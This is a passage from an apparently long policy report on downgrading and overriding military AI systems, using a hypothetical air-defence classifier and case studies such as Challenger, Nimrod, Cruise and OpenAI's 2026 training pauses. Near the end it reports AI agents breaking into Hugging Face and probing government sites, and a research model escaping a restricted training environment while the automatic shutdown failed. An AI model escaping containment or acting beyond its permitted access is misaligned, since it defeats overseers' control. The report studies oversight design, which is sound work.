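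A slow decline can go undetected because the baseline falls along with the score. In a simplified version of Shukla's method, the new baseline is a quarter of the latest score plus three quarters of the old baseline. If the classifier's accuracy falls by 0.1 percentage points a month, the gap between the score and the baseline settles at 0.3 points. After five years, the classifier has lost six points of accuracy, but the gap is still 0.3 points. A fixed limit two points below the original accuracy would catch the decline after 20 months.

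Richard and colleagues therefore recommend pairing adaptive thresholds with a validated fixed reference. The programme should also control who may change that reference. If the trials unit resets it after every routine software update, it will follow the system's recent performance as an adaptive threshold does, only less often. A new reference should require the same kind of evidence as the original approval.

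People's habits can drift as well. Denney and Pai describe "practical drift", in which operators gradually relax safety measures to get better performance, and the lack of accidents makes each step look harmless. A battery crew might first shorten its radar check on quiet days, then on busy ones, and eventually skip it. The classifier's error count would stay the same, so to notice the change the programme has to measure the check itself, for example by recording how long operators take to confirm a label.

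### An enemy who provokes a downgrade

An enemy who uses decoys to provoke a downgrade before a raid will find some triggers easier to set off than others. Anyone who can launch strange-looking balloons or other objects can raise the number of "unknown" labels. Raising the number of friendly aircraft labelled hostile is harder, because the enemy would have to change how those aircraft appear to the camera, perhaps with smoke. The enemy cannot bring forward a trigger tied to a fixed date, but can make the evidence obsolete before that date by introducing a new drone.

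A downgrade provoked by an enemy may still be correct. If balloons confuse the classifier, its tests no longer cover what is in the sky, and leaving it in autonomous engagement could waste interceptors or endanger friendly aircraft. The downgrade is a false alarm only if the classifier's decisions remain reliable while the indicator moves. Requiring a second indicator to confirm the first would prevent some of these false alarms, but it would also make it easier for an enemy to hide a real failure, because suppressing either indicator would prevent the downgrade. When the failure could lead to a mistaken shot, investigating quickly after the downgrade is safer than requiring a second indicator before it.

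Richard and colleagues advise preventing an enemy from learning such thresholds. Secrecy alone may not last, because an enemy can send decoys and watch whether the battery starts to respond more slowly. Crews need to practise confirmed engagement anyway, and doing so at irregular times would make a slower response harder to interpret.

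## Who should hold the authority, and who may override it?

More people should be able to reduce an AI system's role than to restore it. Whoever decides on a downgrade needs to understand the shortfall in evidence, act in time, be free of pressure to keep the system running, and answer for the result. No single official or automatic rule meets all four requirements, so a programme has to divide the authority.

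### The candidates

The table rates seven candidates for the hypothetical air-defence battery.

| Candidate | Knowledge | Speed | Independence | Answerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Sees strange labels but rarely the test evidence | Seconds | Relies on the classifier during a raid | Limited by rank |
| Commander | Knows the mission and the threat; needs a report on the evidence | Minutes or hours | Wants to keep the capability | Clear, through the chain of command |
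| Programme manager | Knows the tests, the contract and the budget | Days | Weak, because a downgrade can cost money and time | Clear for the programme, less so for operations |
| Senior risk owner | Depends on briefings | Days or weeks | Fair, but may have approved the system | Strong, because this official accepted the risk |
| Independent technical authority | Understands the evidence best; knows little about the current battle | Days, or hours if on call | Strong | Weak for the military cost of stopping |
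| Supplier | Understands the model best; knows little about its use | Hours or days | Has a commercial interest | Mainly to the contract and the owners |
| Automatic rule | Covers only what somebody measures | Immediate | Strong once the threshold is fixed | Falls on whoever approved the rule |

The operator is usually the first to see the classifier make errors. If it starts to label helicopters hostile at dusk, the operator can take it out of autonomous engagement before anyone has written a report. The operator's power to downgrade is therefore essential for visible faults. That power does little about flaws in the evidence, because the operator cannot see, for example, that the test images came from the same flights as the training images.

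A commander can weigh the risk of a mistaken shot against the risk of a missed drone. But a downgrade immediately adds work and slows engagements, while its benefit is an accident that never happens, so a commander who is free to wait will often wait. The deadline and default action guard against this delay.

The programme manager should be able to reduce a system's role but not to keep the system in that role after a trigger. MIL-STD-882E already reserves the acceptance of high and serious risks for more senior officials. These officials can refuse a risk, but they learn about the system from briefings that its supporters may have written, and they may have to admit that an earlier approval no longer holds. They are better suited to slower decisions, such as whether to restore the system's role, with somebody outside the programme presenting the evidence.

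An automatic rule works at any hour. *AI Deployment Authorisation* proposes one that scores a deployment from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment, effects on third parties, control and auditability. In the standard version, the lowest score must reach the threshold, so good control cannot make up for poor auditability. If required evidence is missing, the rule blocks the deployment or sends it to a person for review. This suits simple matters of fact, such as an expired test, but not disputes about an argument, because no score changes automatically when a reviewer finds, for example, that two sets of images overlap.

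For the battery, these strengths suggest that an expired test should start the downgrade automatically, and that operators and the trials unit should be able to order one at once. The sector commander would be the decision-holder, and the next commander up could briefly override. The risk owner would restore the old role after independent testers had confirmed the new evidence.

### Whether independent testers have enough staff

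That division depends on testers who have the skill and time to disagree with a programme. Karner, Knack and colleagues (2026) reviewed government guidance and interviewed 15 people from government and industry for *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*. Interviewees described "pockets of excellence" in British defence but called its capabilities for AI assurance "nascent". Several thought outside firms were critical because the ministry lacks the staff to do the work alone. One said that colleagues see assurance as standing still and value it less than "running toward delivery".

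Another interviewee described an arrangement in which the government sets the thresholds, outside firms test systems against them, and the government validates the results through its own tests or a third party's. This would let a small public team oversee many systems without giving up control of the standard. The team would still need enough expertise to reject a contractor's report.

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation heads a test office that Congress created to judge weapons independently of the people who buy them. In 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to its staff, saying some of its work was redundant. Critics in Congress objected that this would weaken oversight.

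A downgrade rule can limit the damage from such cuts. If the testers have not finished their review by the deadline, the system should move to its smaller role. A shortage of testers would then restrict more systems, and commanders who wanted those systems back in their larger roles would have a reason to ask for more testers. If the system instead kept its role until the review was complete, cutting the test office would make downgrades less likely.

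### Many may stop, few may restore

On a military firing range, anyone who sees a danger may call a ceasefire, but only the person in charge may restart the firing. The same rule can apply to an AI system, and a short calculation shows its benefits and drawbacks.

Suppose five people can see the battery's records. Within a month, each has a 50% chance of noticing a real shortfall and a 2% chance of ordering an unnecessary downgrade. The results below assume that they judge independently.

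| Rule | Chance of catching a real shortfall in a month | Chance of an unnecessary downgrade in a month |
|---|---|---|
| Any one person may downgrade | 97% | 9.6% |
| Two people must agree | 81% | 0.4% |

Under the single-person rule, the battery would have about one unnecessary downgrade a year. That is acceptable if the classifier only moves to confirmed engagement while somebody checks the report. It may not be acceptable if the result is a suspension during a raid, so the commander should hold the power to suspend. The calculation also assumes that the five people judge independently, but they may all miss the same mistake if they read the same monthly summary.

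People will not use this power if they expect punishment for an honest error, or if one mistaken report would take the classifier away for months. The programme should therefore treat cancelling a downgrade separately from restoring a system. If an operator misread the log and the evidence never fell short, the trials unit could confirm this and the commander could cancel the downgrade the same day. If the evidence did fall short, the battery would have to go through restoration.

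### Fresh evidence for restoration

The evidence needed for restoration depends on why the classifier lost its role.

| Reason for the downgrade | Fresh evidence needed | Not enough |
|---|---|---|
| An expired test | A pass with the current software and surroundings | The old result |
| Too many errors | An explanation of the errors, a repair, and trials after the repair | A lower count with no explanation |
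| A move to a new area | Trials against the aircraft, birds and weather found there | More flights in the old area |
| A software change | Tests of the new version | The old version's service record |
| A flaw in the argument | A corrected argument that an independent reviewer accepts, with new data if the old data caused the flaw | A repeat of the flawed test |

A month with few errors is particularly weak evidence after an alarm. In the earlier example, four batteries had 1,000 checked identifications a month, and a tolerable classifier made one error a month on average. A classifier with triple that rate still has a 20% chance of making no more than one error in the next month. If the programme allowed at most three errors over three months, that classifier would pass only 2% of the time, while one with half the tolerable error rate would pass 93% of the time.

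Passing that check would suggest that the error rate is no longer three times too high, but it would not re-establish, with 95% confidence, that the classifier makes at most one error in 1,000. That takes 2,995 error-free trials, or about three months of service. The programme could use the easier check to return the classifier from cueing to confirmed engagement, and require all 2,995 error-free trials before autonomous engagement. Data from cueing and confirmed engagement count towards the total as long as the software and surroundings stay the same.

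The official who would accept the risk of the larger role should sign off on restoring it. That official should see the original objection alongside the answer to it, and the new tests should include the failure that caused the downgrade, as Eide and Holt recommend. Although evidence can expire with time, the programme should not set a date for the old role to return automatically, because the passage of time does not show that a fault has gone.

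### When communications fail

A battery that loses contact with its headquarters cannot report a trigger or receive a decision, so the rule should name a successor at each level and set how long the battery waits before that person takes over. For example, if nobody can reach the sector commander for 30 minutes, the senior officer at the battery could become the decision-holder.

This officer needs full power to reduce the classifier's role, but only a narrow power to override. An officer cut off from headquarters might keep the classifier in autonomous engagement during an attack, then report the reasons when contact returned. American nuclear plants likewise let a senior operator in the control room approve an emergency departure from the licence. The battery should also store the expiry dates of its tests locally. If it had to wait for a message from headquarters, a broken radio would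 let it keep relying on expired tests.

Loss of contact should change who decides, but should not by itself change what the classifier may do. If every lost link caused a downgrade, an enemy could slow the battery by jamming its radios. If a lost link cancelled the downgrade rules, jamming could leave the battery firing autonomously on bad evidence. Roles that depend on the link are an exception. If the operator who confirms each shot sits in a distant headquarters, the battery must hold fire or hand the task to its own crew when the link fails. Directive 3000.09 similarly bars semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms from choosing new targets by themselves when they lose communications.

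### Systems that allies share

Two allies might run the same classifier and send its labels to a shared map of the sky. If one finds that the classifier mislabels helicopters in sea haze and downgrades it, the other may keep firing based on the classifier's labels, and the first may still see them on the map.

Each government is responsible for its own forces, so neither should be able to decide whether the other's classifier stays in a role. To protect themselves from each other's decisions, the allies could agree to report any downgrade within an hour, and to attach to every label the software version and current role of the classifier that produced it. A crew could then ignore labels from a classifier that its own country no longer trusts. A country could disclose that it had downgraded a certain version for use in haze while keeping its test data and thresholds secret.

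Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, argue that allies need compatible ways to record where data came from, apply restrictions, keep logs and obtain human authorisation, but do not need identical models. Their proposal is conceptual and untested, but it would let a restriction pass between allies that buy from different companies. Allies would still have to agree on what happens when one considers another's evidence too weak.

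### Decisions written into the contract

In a brief for CSIS, Di Cooke proposes settling some of these decisions when Britain's Ministry of Defence awards a contract. The contract would list the conditions that prompt a decision on retraining: signs of drift in the model's performance, incident reports from operators, significant changes in the operating environment, and changes in defence policy. It would also name the owner of each decision. A Responsible AI Senior Officer would handle routine cases and refer material changes to the more senior officials who approve risk under JSP 936.

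These triggers require retraining but not suspension. If the battery moved to the untested coast, its Responsible AI Senior Officer might promptly order retraining on coastal images. The supplier could take three months to deliver the new version, and the old one could stay in use for autonomous engagement throughout. Another clause would need to specify the classifier's permitted role from the trigger until the new version qualified. Because the Responsible AI Senior Officer does not command the battery, that clause would also have to bind the commander.

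Cooke proposes a faster route for routine updates, such as retraining on recent data from the same operating domain. A new architecture, a new domain or a changed risk profile would still need full requalification. The Defence AI Centre would publish criteria for deciding which updates qualify for the faster route, and the programme's technical and assurance authority would authorise its use on each contract. Cooke cites the European Defence Agency, which noted in 2025 that military AI needs updates too often to repeat the full qualification cycle for every one.

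A faster route would make restoration more practical, since a repaired classifier would not have to wait for a full cycle. However, the risk depends on how the model's behaviour changed, which the proposed categories do not capture because they describe what developers changed. The criteria should therefore require comparing the old and new versions on images that the developers have not seen. Updates that show a large difference should go through full requalification.

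The brief also calls for published minimum levels of assurance for each of JSP 936's five risk ratings. These would give risk owners the common standard that the policy now lacks. They would also make an override easier to recognise, because the official who signed it would know which minimum the system no longer met. But a single level for every "major" risk could not specify the battery's error rate, so each programme would still have to translate it into its own limits. Cooke would also protect funding for monitoring and retraining, because staff may stop doing unfunded work long before anyone cancels the duty.

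### Who signs an override, and for how long

American policy for civilian agencies has the most complete terms for an override. Memorandum M-25-21 (2025), from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. Agencies must safely discontinue any use that does not comply.

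An agency's chief AI officer may waive a requirement for one application after writing a risk assessment specific to that system and its context. The officer may do so only if meeting the requirement would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer cannot delegate this power downwards, must recertify each waiver every year, and may revoke it at any time. A significant change in the conditions of use requires a new assessment. Within 30 days of granting or revoking a waiver, the officer reports its scope, justification and evidence to OMB, and the agency normally publishes a summary.

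These terms would not govern the battery, because M-25-21 exempts national security systems, as Mondaq's *OMB Directs Agencies to Accelerate AI Adoption and Devise Governance Strategy* notes. Another weakness is that the official who grants waivers must also promote the use of AI. The memorandum partly addresses this by requiring an independent review process before anyone accepts the risk of a high-impact use.

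The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) allows temporary exceptions for national security, though for a different purpose. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, as far as the law allows, but they may make exceptions where national security requires it. Although the president wanted AI adopted faster, the memorandum limits each exception to one year and requires the head of the agency to personally report it in writing to two presidential assistants within 30 days.

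### The Pentagon's argument for speed

Hegseth took a looser approach in January 2026 at the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War. His *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026) creates a monthly Barrier Removal Board, overseen by the under secretary for research and engineering, that may waive any requirement not in statute. The strategy lists test and evaluation, certification and authorisations to operate among the areas where the department must eliminate "blockers".

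Hegseth's main reason is that military AI is a race. In the strategy's words, "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Commercial models improve so quickly that forces using models months or years old would fall behind, so the department wants to field the latest ones within 30 days of their public release. It also expects to learn more by giving operators the systems and collecting feedback within days. According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said that the department now treats such barriers as operational risks rather than bureaucratic inconveniences.

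This argument has some merit, because a board that meets every month is better than several offices that can each delay a system indefinitely. The strategy also gives each of its seven leading projects a single accountable leader, which addresses one of the most common complaints about military AI.

*Governance as a "Blocker"*, a legal commentary, replies that the strategy treats oversight and speed as a zero-sum trade-off. It argues that the board turns governance from a baseline into a negotiable exception. It also criticises the strategy's requirement that contracts allow "any lawful use", because this shifts responsibility for managing risk to the government.

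The critics are right that the strategy lets the board waive a requirement without giving written reasons, setting an end date or restricting the system while the waiver lasts, although the department could add such terms. The 30-day target is also hard to reconcile with thorough testing, such as the battery's 150 days of trials.

The case for early deployment also depends on quick withdrawal, yet the strategy sets measures only for deployment speed, use and effect on missions. The board could presumably waive a programme's own downgrade rule too, since that rule would not be in statute. Congress could prevent this by putting a few basic terms into law, such as an end date and a signature for every override.

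The next table sets the three American powers beside a possible override for the battery.

| Term | M-25-21 waiver | NSPM-11 exception | Barrier Removal Board waiver | Possible override for the battery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The chief AI officer, without delegation | The agency, whose head reports it personally | The board | The next commander up, and a more senior official for each renewal |
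| Grounds | Greater overall risk, or an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations | Necessary for national security | Removing an obstacle to fast fielding | The smaller role would be more dangerous in the present raid |
| Duration | Yearly certification | One year at most | None stated | 24 hours |
| Record | Written assessment, report within 30 days, public summary | Written report within 30 days | None stated | Written order before the override takes effect, copied to the trials unit |

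The battery's written order could be a single page. It would identify the trigger and the measured value, explain why confirmed engagement would be more dangerous, and list any substitute precautions, such as routing friendly helicopters around the sector. *AI Deployment Authorisation* would keep the evidence behind each decision in a form that reveals any later alteration, and the evidence behind an override should be kept the same way. The override should do no more than preserve the system's present role. Each renewal should require new reasons, because a threat that lasts for weeks gives the programme time to run the missing tests.

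### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier can restrict a model through contract terms, or later by changing or withdrawing the model. Wei and Shu add that a supplier can influence an armed force less directly, because the force may be able to see how a model works only through the supplier's documents, and its staff may gradually adapt their habits to what the model will and will not do. Wei and Shu propose asking of every system whether the mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification.

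In 2026 the AI company Anthropic and the Defense Department fought over such restrictions. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) draws on the appeal court's account. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". On 24 February Hegseth demanded that the company accept "all lawful uses" within three days. It refused, and on 3 March he formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days.

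The department's case is about who controls a tool that forces depend on. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the appeal court's majority held that the department had reasonable grounds to fear that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it performing tasks the contract allowed. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute makes the related argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations.

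Anthropic replies that the government was free to buy from somebody else. Its lawyer told the court that Hegseth had to consider less intrusive measures before using a label normally reserved for companies from adversary countries, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The company also says the department punished it for its views. In its first motion, summarised in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic argued that the government contradicted itself by treating Claude as too risky for other contractors to use while requiring Anthropic to keep supplying it to the department for up to six months.

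The courts have split so far. On 27 August a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic, and Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). On 25 September the appeal court in Washington, D.C., ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on a separate designation under a different law, so the Pentagon may continue to remove Claude. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear that case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in November, and Morse thinks the full court will probably rehear it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

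Neither ruling settles how much say a supplier should have when assurance evidence falls short. A limit that both sides accept before signing is like a role, because commanders can plan around it. Letting a supplier switch off the classifier during a raid is far more dangerous, and under NSPM-11, agencies must rule that out by contract or other means.

The dispute also shows how long it can take to replace a model. The 180 days ended on 2 September. Nine days later, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the department was still preparing to complete the move for classified work. A customer that badly wanted to stop using a model needed more than six months, which is a strong reason to have a fallback ready before a suspension. Cooke's brief recommends contract terms that would help: minimum notice before a supplier withdraws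 or changes a service, copies of the model and its training data held by a neutral third party, and a successor named in advance.

Those terms protect the customer from the supplier, but crews also need protection from a flaw that only the supplier knows about. The contract could oblige the supplier to report any serious flaw at once to a named official, who would have 24 hours to respond. If the official did nothing, the battery's own software would move the classifier to confirmed engagement. The supplier's warning would then take effect without giving the company direct control over the classifier.

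## Do limits set in advance hold under pressure?

Limits set in advance have tended to fail when the people who wanted to continue could also waive them. They have held better when the measurement was simple, the restriction was small, or someone outside the programme could impose it. Most of the well-documented cases are disasters, so they are better evidence of how limits fail than of how often they fail.

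### Challenger: a limit that one manager could waive

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after hot gas leaked through a joint in one of its two solid rocket boosters. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, a primary and a secondary that served as backup. Field joints connected the segments assembled at the launch site, and a separate joint connected the nozzle. The contractor Morton Thiokol built the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center managed them.

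NASA had set a limit six months earlier. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, Thiokol took apart a nozzle joint from an earlier flight on 25 June 1985 and found that the primary O-ring had never sealed. Gas had eroded 0.171 inches of it and 0.032 inches of the secondary ring. Thiokol had calculated that a primary ring would lose at most 0.090 inches, and a laboratory test had shown that a ring could still seal after losing 0.095 inches. NASA had relied on the small margin between those two figures when it approved flights with eroded seals.

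In July Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, and a committee there placed a launch constraint on the shuttle. Under Marshall's definition, a constraint stayed in place until engineers resolved the problem or had good reason to conclude that the problem "will not occur" on the next flight. Mulloy waived the constraint for six flights in a row and then for Challenger. Five of those six flights returned with erosion or signs of hot gas at an O-ring in a nozzle joint.

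Mulloy described a weaker rule to the commission. In his account, a constraint meant that managers had to review the latest damage at the next readiness meeting and check that it was within their experience and tests. But every damaged seal that didn't cause an accident added to that experience, which made the next waiver easier to justify.

Mulloy had imposed the constraint and also had the final say on waiving it. NASA's procedures required Marshall to report constraints to the next level of management, but Marshall apparently did not do so. The commission found that the senior officials responsible for the launch knew about neither the constraint nor the waivers. A detailed briefing on seal erosion at NASA headquarters in August 1985 had recommended faster work on the problem but concluded that flying was safe.

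The waivers relied partly on a leak check, in which workers used air pressure to test whether the primary ring could seal. At lower pressures, putty in the joint could hide a bad seal, so Marshall raised the pressure to 200 pounds per square inch. The higher pressure blew holes in the putty, which was meant to protect the rings from hot gas, and so made damage more common. The share of flights with damage in the nozzle joint rose from 12% to 56% after the first increase in pressure, and to 88% after the second.

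The constraint also applied only to the nozzle joint, but Challenger's leak was in a field joint. The astronaut Sally Ride, a member of the commission, asked Mulloy why the failed prediction for one joint had not cast doubt on the similar analysis for the other. Mulloy replied that the field joints already had the stronger leak check. Ride was describing an undercutting defeater, because the nozzle damage removed a reason for believing that a field joint would hold. A programme that finds an error in one calculation should look for other claims that depend on the same reasoning.

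Even the record of the constraint was unreliable. In December 1985 Thiokol asked Marshall to close the O-ring problem, giving 17 reasons, including tests it had not yet done. Marshall's records then listed the constraint as closed on 18 December, but Mulloy and a colleague told the commission that this was a mistake.

On the evening before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest earlier flight. The company's managers then reversed the recommendation, and a manager at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center decided not to tell the next level up. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later testified that they felt they had to prove the launch was unsafe.

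The flight records supported the engineers. On all four earlier flights with joints colder than 65°F, a field joint showed erosion, soot or heat damage. Only three of the 20 warmer flights showed any of these, although NASA lost the boosters from one of the 20 at sea. Challenger's joints were at 31°F. With a written temperature limit agreed months before, the engineers would not have had to win that argument overnight.

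### How repeated waivers come to seem normal

*Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, a NASA history volume, explains that people at NASA gradually redefined abnormal events as normal, a process the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the "normalization of deviance". They did this with the O-rings before the Challenger disaster, and with foam striking the wing before the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003.

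Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes Vaughan's account of selecting three of the most controversial apparent rule violations for close study. She had expected to find misconduct but concluded that the managers had been following NASA's rules. If she is right, an auditor who only checked that each waiver had the right signature might have found nothing wrong.

A run of successful flights was also weaker evidence than it seemed. Let *r* be the chance of disaster on each flight. The chance that six flights in a row return safely is:

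(1 − *r*)⁶

The probability of six safe flights is 94% if *r* is 1%, and still 53% if *r* is 10%. Someone who initially thought these two risks equally likely should, after six safe flights, still assign a 36% probability to the 10% risk. By the method used earlier for the classifier's trials, six safe flights show with 95% confidence only that the risk is below about 39%.

The hypothetical air-defence battery could drift in the same way. Suppose its commanders renew a 24-hour override every day for a week. Ten friendly aircraft pass each day, and the classifier makes no mistakes. Those 70 aircraft can't support an error limit below about one in 24, but by the eighth day the override will feel routine. The programme could make a third renewal automatically trigger an outside review of the evidence.

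### Nimrod: open hazards and an unclear owner

RAF Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, soon after refuelling in flight, and everyone on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's review concluded that escaped fuel had probably ignited on a hot duct. The aircraft had a safety case, which BAE Systems had prepared for the Ministry of Defence only a few years earlier.

The limit was the requirement to identify each hazard and show that its risk was acceptable. BAE's engineers left many of the Nimrod's hazards "open" or unclassified, often with only a recommendation for further work. The evidence on an open hazard is clearly insufficient, because nobody has established whether the aircraft is safe in that respect. But no rule restricted the aircraft while hazards remained open, so the Nimrods kept flying and refuelling in the air.

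Several organisations could have objected. Haddon-Cave found that BAE did not tell the ministry how many hazards it had left open. The ministry's project team did not check the work properly, and the independent adviser, QinetiQ, endorsed it without reading BAE's reports. Most people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

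Haddon-Cave also criticised how the ministry had divided responsibility for airworthiness. The project team leader was responsible for the aircraft's safety as well as its cost and availability, and had delegated the safety case to a more junior official. After the review, the ministry set up the Military Aviation Authority and the system of duty holders. This addressed who was responsible for airworthiness, although a duty holder still depends on others to report which hazards remain open.

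The RAF eventually stopped refuelling the Nimrod in flight, after another aircraft leaked fuel during the procedure in 2007, but it kept the fleet in service. The coroner at the crew's inquest wanted the whole fleet grounded, and the government refused. The restriction shows that the Nimrod could do useful work without refuelling in the air, though its flights were shorter. If the safety case had tied each open hazard to the activity it affected, the ministry could have imposed the same restriction before XV230 was lost.

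### Boeing 737 MAX: an estimate that grounded nothing

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, in Indonesia in 2018 and in Ethiopia in 2019. In both, flight-control software responded to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the aircraft's nose down. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) could have grounded the aircraft after the first crash. Instead, it told pilots which procedure to use if the problem recurred, and Boeing began to revise the software.

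After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, the FAA's analysts estimated that, without a correction, the fleet would suffer many more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. It grounded them only after the second crash, when regulators in China, Europe and elsewhere had already done so.

A lifetime estimate can sound alarming and still seem to justify a short delay. Suppose analysts predict twelve crashes over 40 years, an average of 0.3 a year. (These figures are invented.) The chance of at least one crash during five months of repairs is then:

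1 − e^(−0.3 × 5/12) ≈ 12%

But a new fleet is small. If it has a tenth of the aircraft it will average over its lifetime, the chance over those five months is only about 1.2%, and an official might accept that risk to avoid grounding a popular aircraft.

That smaller figure should also have raised doubts, because at that rate the chance of any crash in the aircraft's first 18 months would be about 4%, yet one had already happened. Either the airlines had been unlucky, or the new instructions to pilots had made the aircraft much safer, or the estimate was too low. The benefit of those instructions depended on an assumption about how crews would react to several alarms at once, which engineers could have tested in a simulator.

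The FAA had a risk estimate and the power to ground the aircraft, but no rule setting how high the estimate had to be to require grounding. Officials could therefore treat even a correct estimate as one consideration among many. The grounding by other countries also shows the value of letting several authorities stop a system independently, since passengers in those countries did not have to wait for the FAA.

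### Cruise: a real downgrade of an AI system

Cruise, a company owned mostly by General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issued separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and offering rides to the public. These permits gave the state a ladder of roles, much like the battery's, before it needed one.

The first restriction came in August 2023, after several incidents, including a collision between a Cruise taxi and a fire engine on an emergency call. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet while the agency investigated, and the company agreed. The smaller fleet should have had about half as many crashes a day, but the software kept the same authority over each remaining car, and each was as likely to crash as before.

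In October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi struck her and stopped, then dragged her along the road as it tried to pull over. The DMV suspended both of Cruise's driverless permits that month but left its permit for testing with a safety driver in force. It said the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the DMV, Cruise at first did not show it the part of the video in which the taxi dragged the woman. Cruise disputed this.

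The October decision was a true downgrade because it put a person back in control of every car but let Cruise keep collecting data. It rested on both kinds of grounds for action, since the dragging was bad behaviour and doubts about the company's honesty weakened all the evidence it supplied. A regulator that cannot trust a company's reports has less reason to rely on its system, even if the system's crash rate has not changed.

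The DMV had not published a crash rate or type of reporting failure that would automatically trigger either step, so it had to decide on each after people had been hurt. The separate permits still made those decisions easier, because officials did not have to choose between allowing unrestricted driverless service and closing the company down.

### OpenAI: two pauses in 2026

AI developers have begun to set comparable limits on themselves. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development. An internal group recommends the safeguards, OpenAI's leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees those decisions.

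In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. On 7 August, OpenAI decided that its next model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company immediately required monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models and said its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, more than three weeks after the monitoring requirement took effect.

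The company's monitoring procedure also sets a default. When a serious alert arrives, the staff on call have 30 minutes to establish that it is false, and they are expected to pause the activity if they cannot. Haddon-Cave wanted the same burden of proof for aircraft. One weakness is that the monitors rely partly on the model's written reasoning, which does not always reflect what a model is doing, according to research cited by Fortune (2026).

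A month later the procedure faced a real emergency. On 20 September a research model found a way to reach the internet from a restricted training environment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) gives the timing:

| Step | Time taken |
|---|---|
| The monitor raises an alert | Within 15 minutes |
| A person acknowledges it | 3 minutes |
| The automatic shutdown stops the run | It failed |
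| Somebody stops the run by hand | About two and a half hours |

The problem was detected, but the response failed. If this was a serious alert under the August procedure, staff overran their 30-minute limit by about two hours. Testing only the alarm would have missed this weakness, so the battery's exercises should include actually switching to confirmed engagement, with the automatic step disabled in some of them.

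OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Lawmakers and experts pressed AI companies to slow down, while President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company tightened its security and barred internet access before it resumed.

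OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the procedures that followed. A run now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and staff can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of giving the order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). If someone had given that order when they acknowledged the September alert, the model would have stopped after less than 19 minutes instead of nearly three hours. The 35 seconds exclude the time people take to notice a problem and decide to act, which will usually be much longer.

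These pauses are good evidence that a company can stop expensive work under a rule it wrote itself. OpenAI says its new security requirements caused "great cost and delays", and estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. But the company also decided when its own safeguards were good enough, and outsiders could not check what it meant by "confident". It was also under intense public scrutiny at the time. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* describes commercial pressure as the real test of the framework. A pause that was over by 1 October, 11 days after the escape, is a mild version of that test.

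OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* may eventually make the decision easier to check. The company now believes developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run of this kind. It calls full safety cases an aspiration because each new level of capability brings hard-to-predict behaviour.

### Anthropic: changing the limit instead of waiving it

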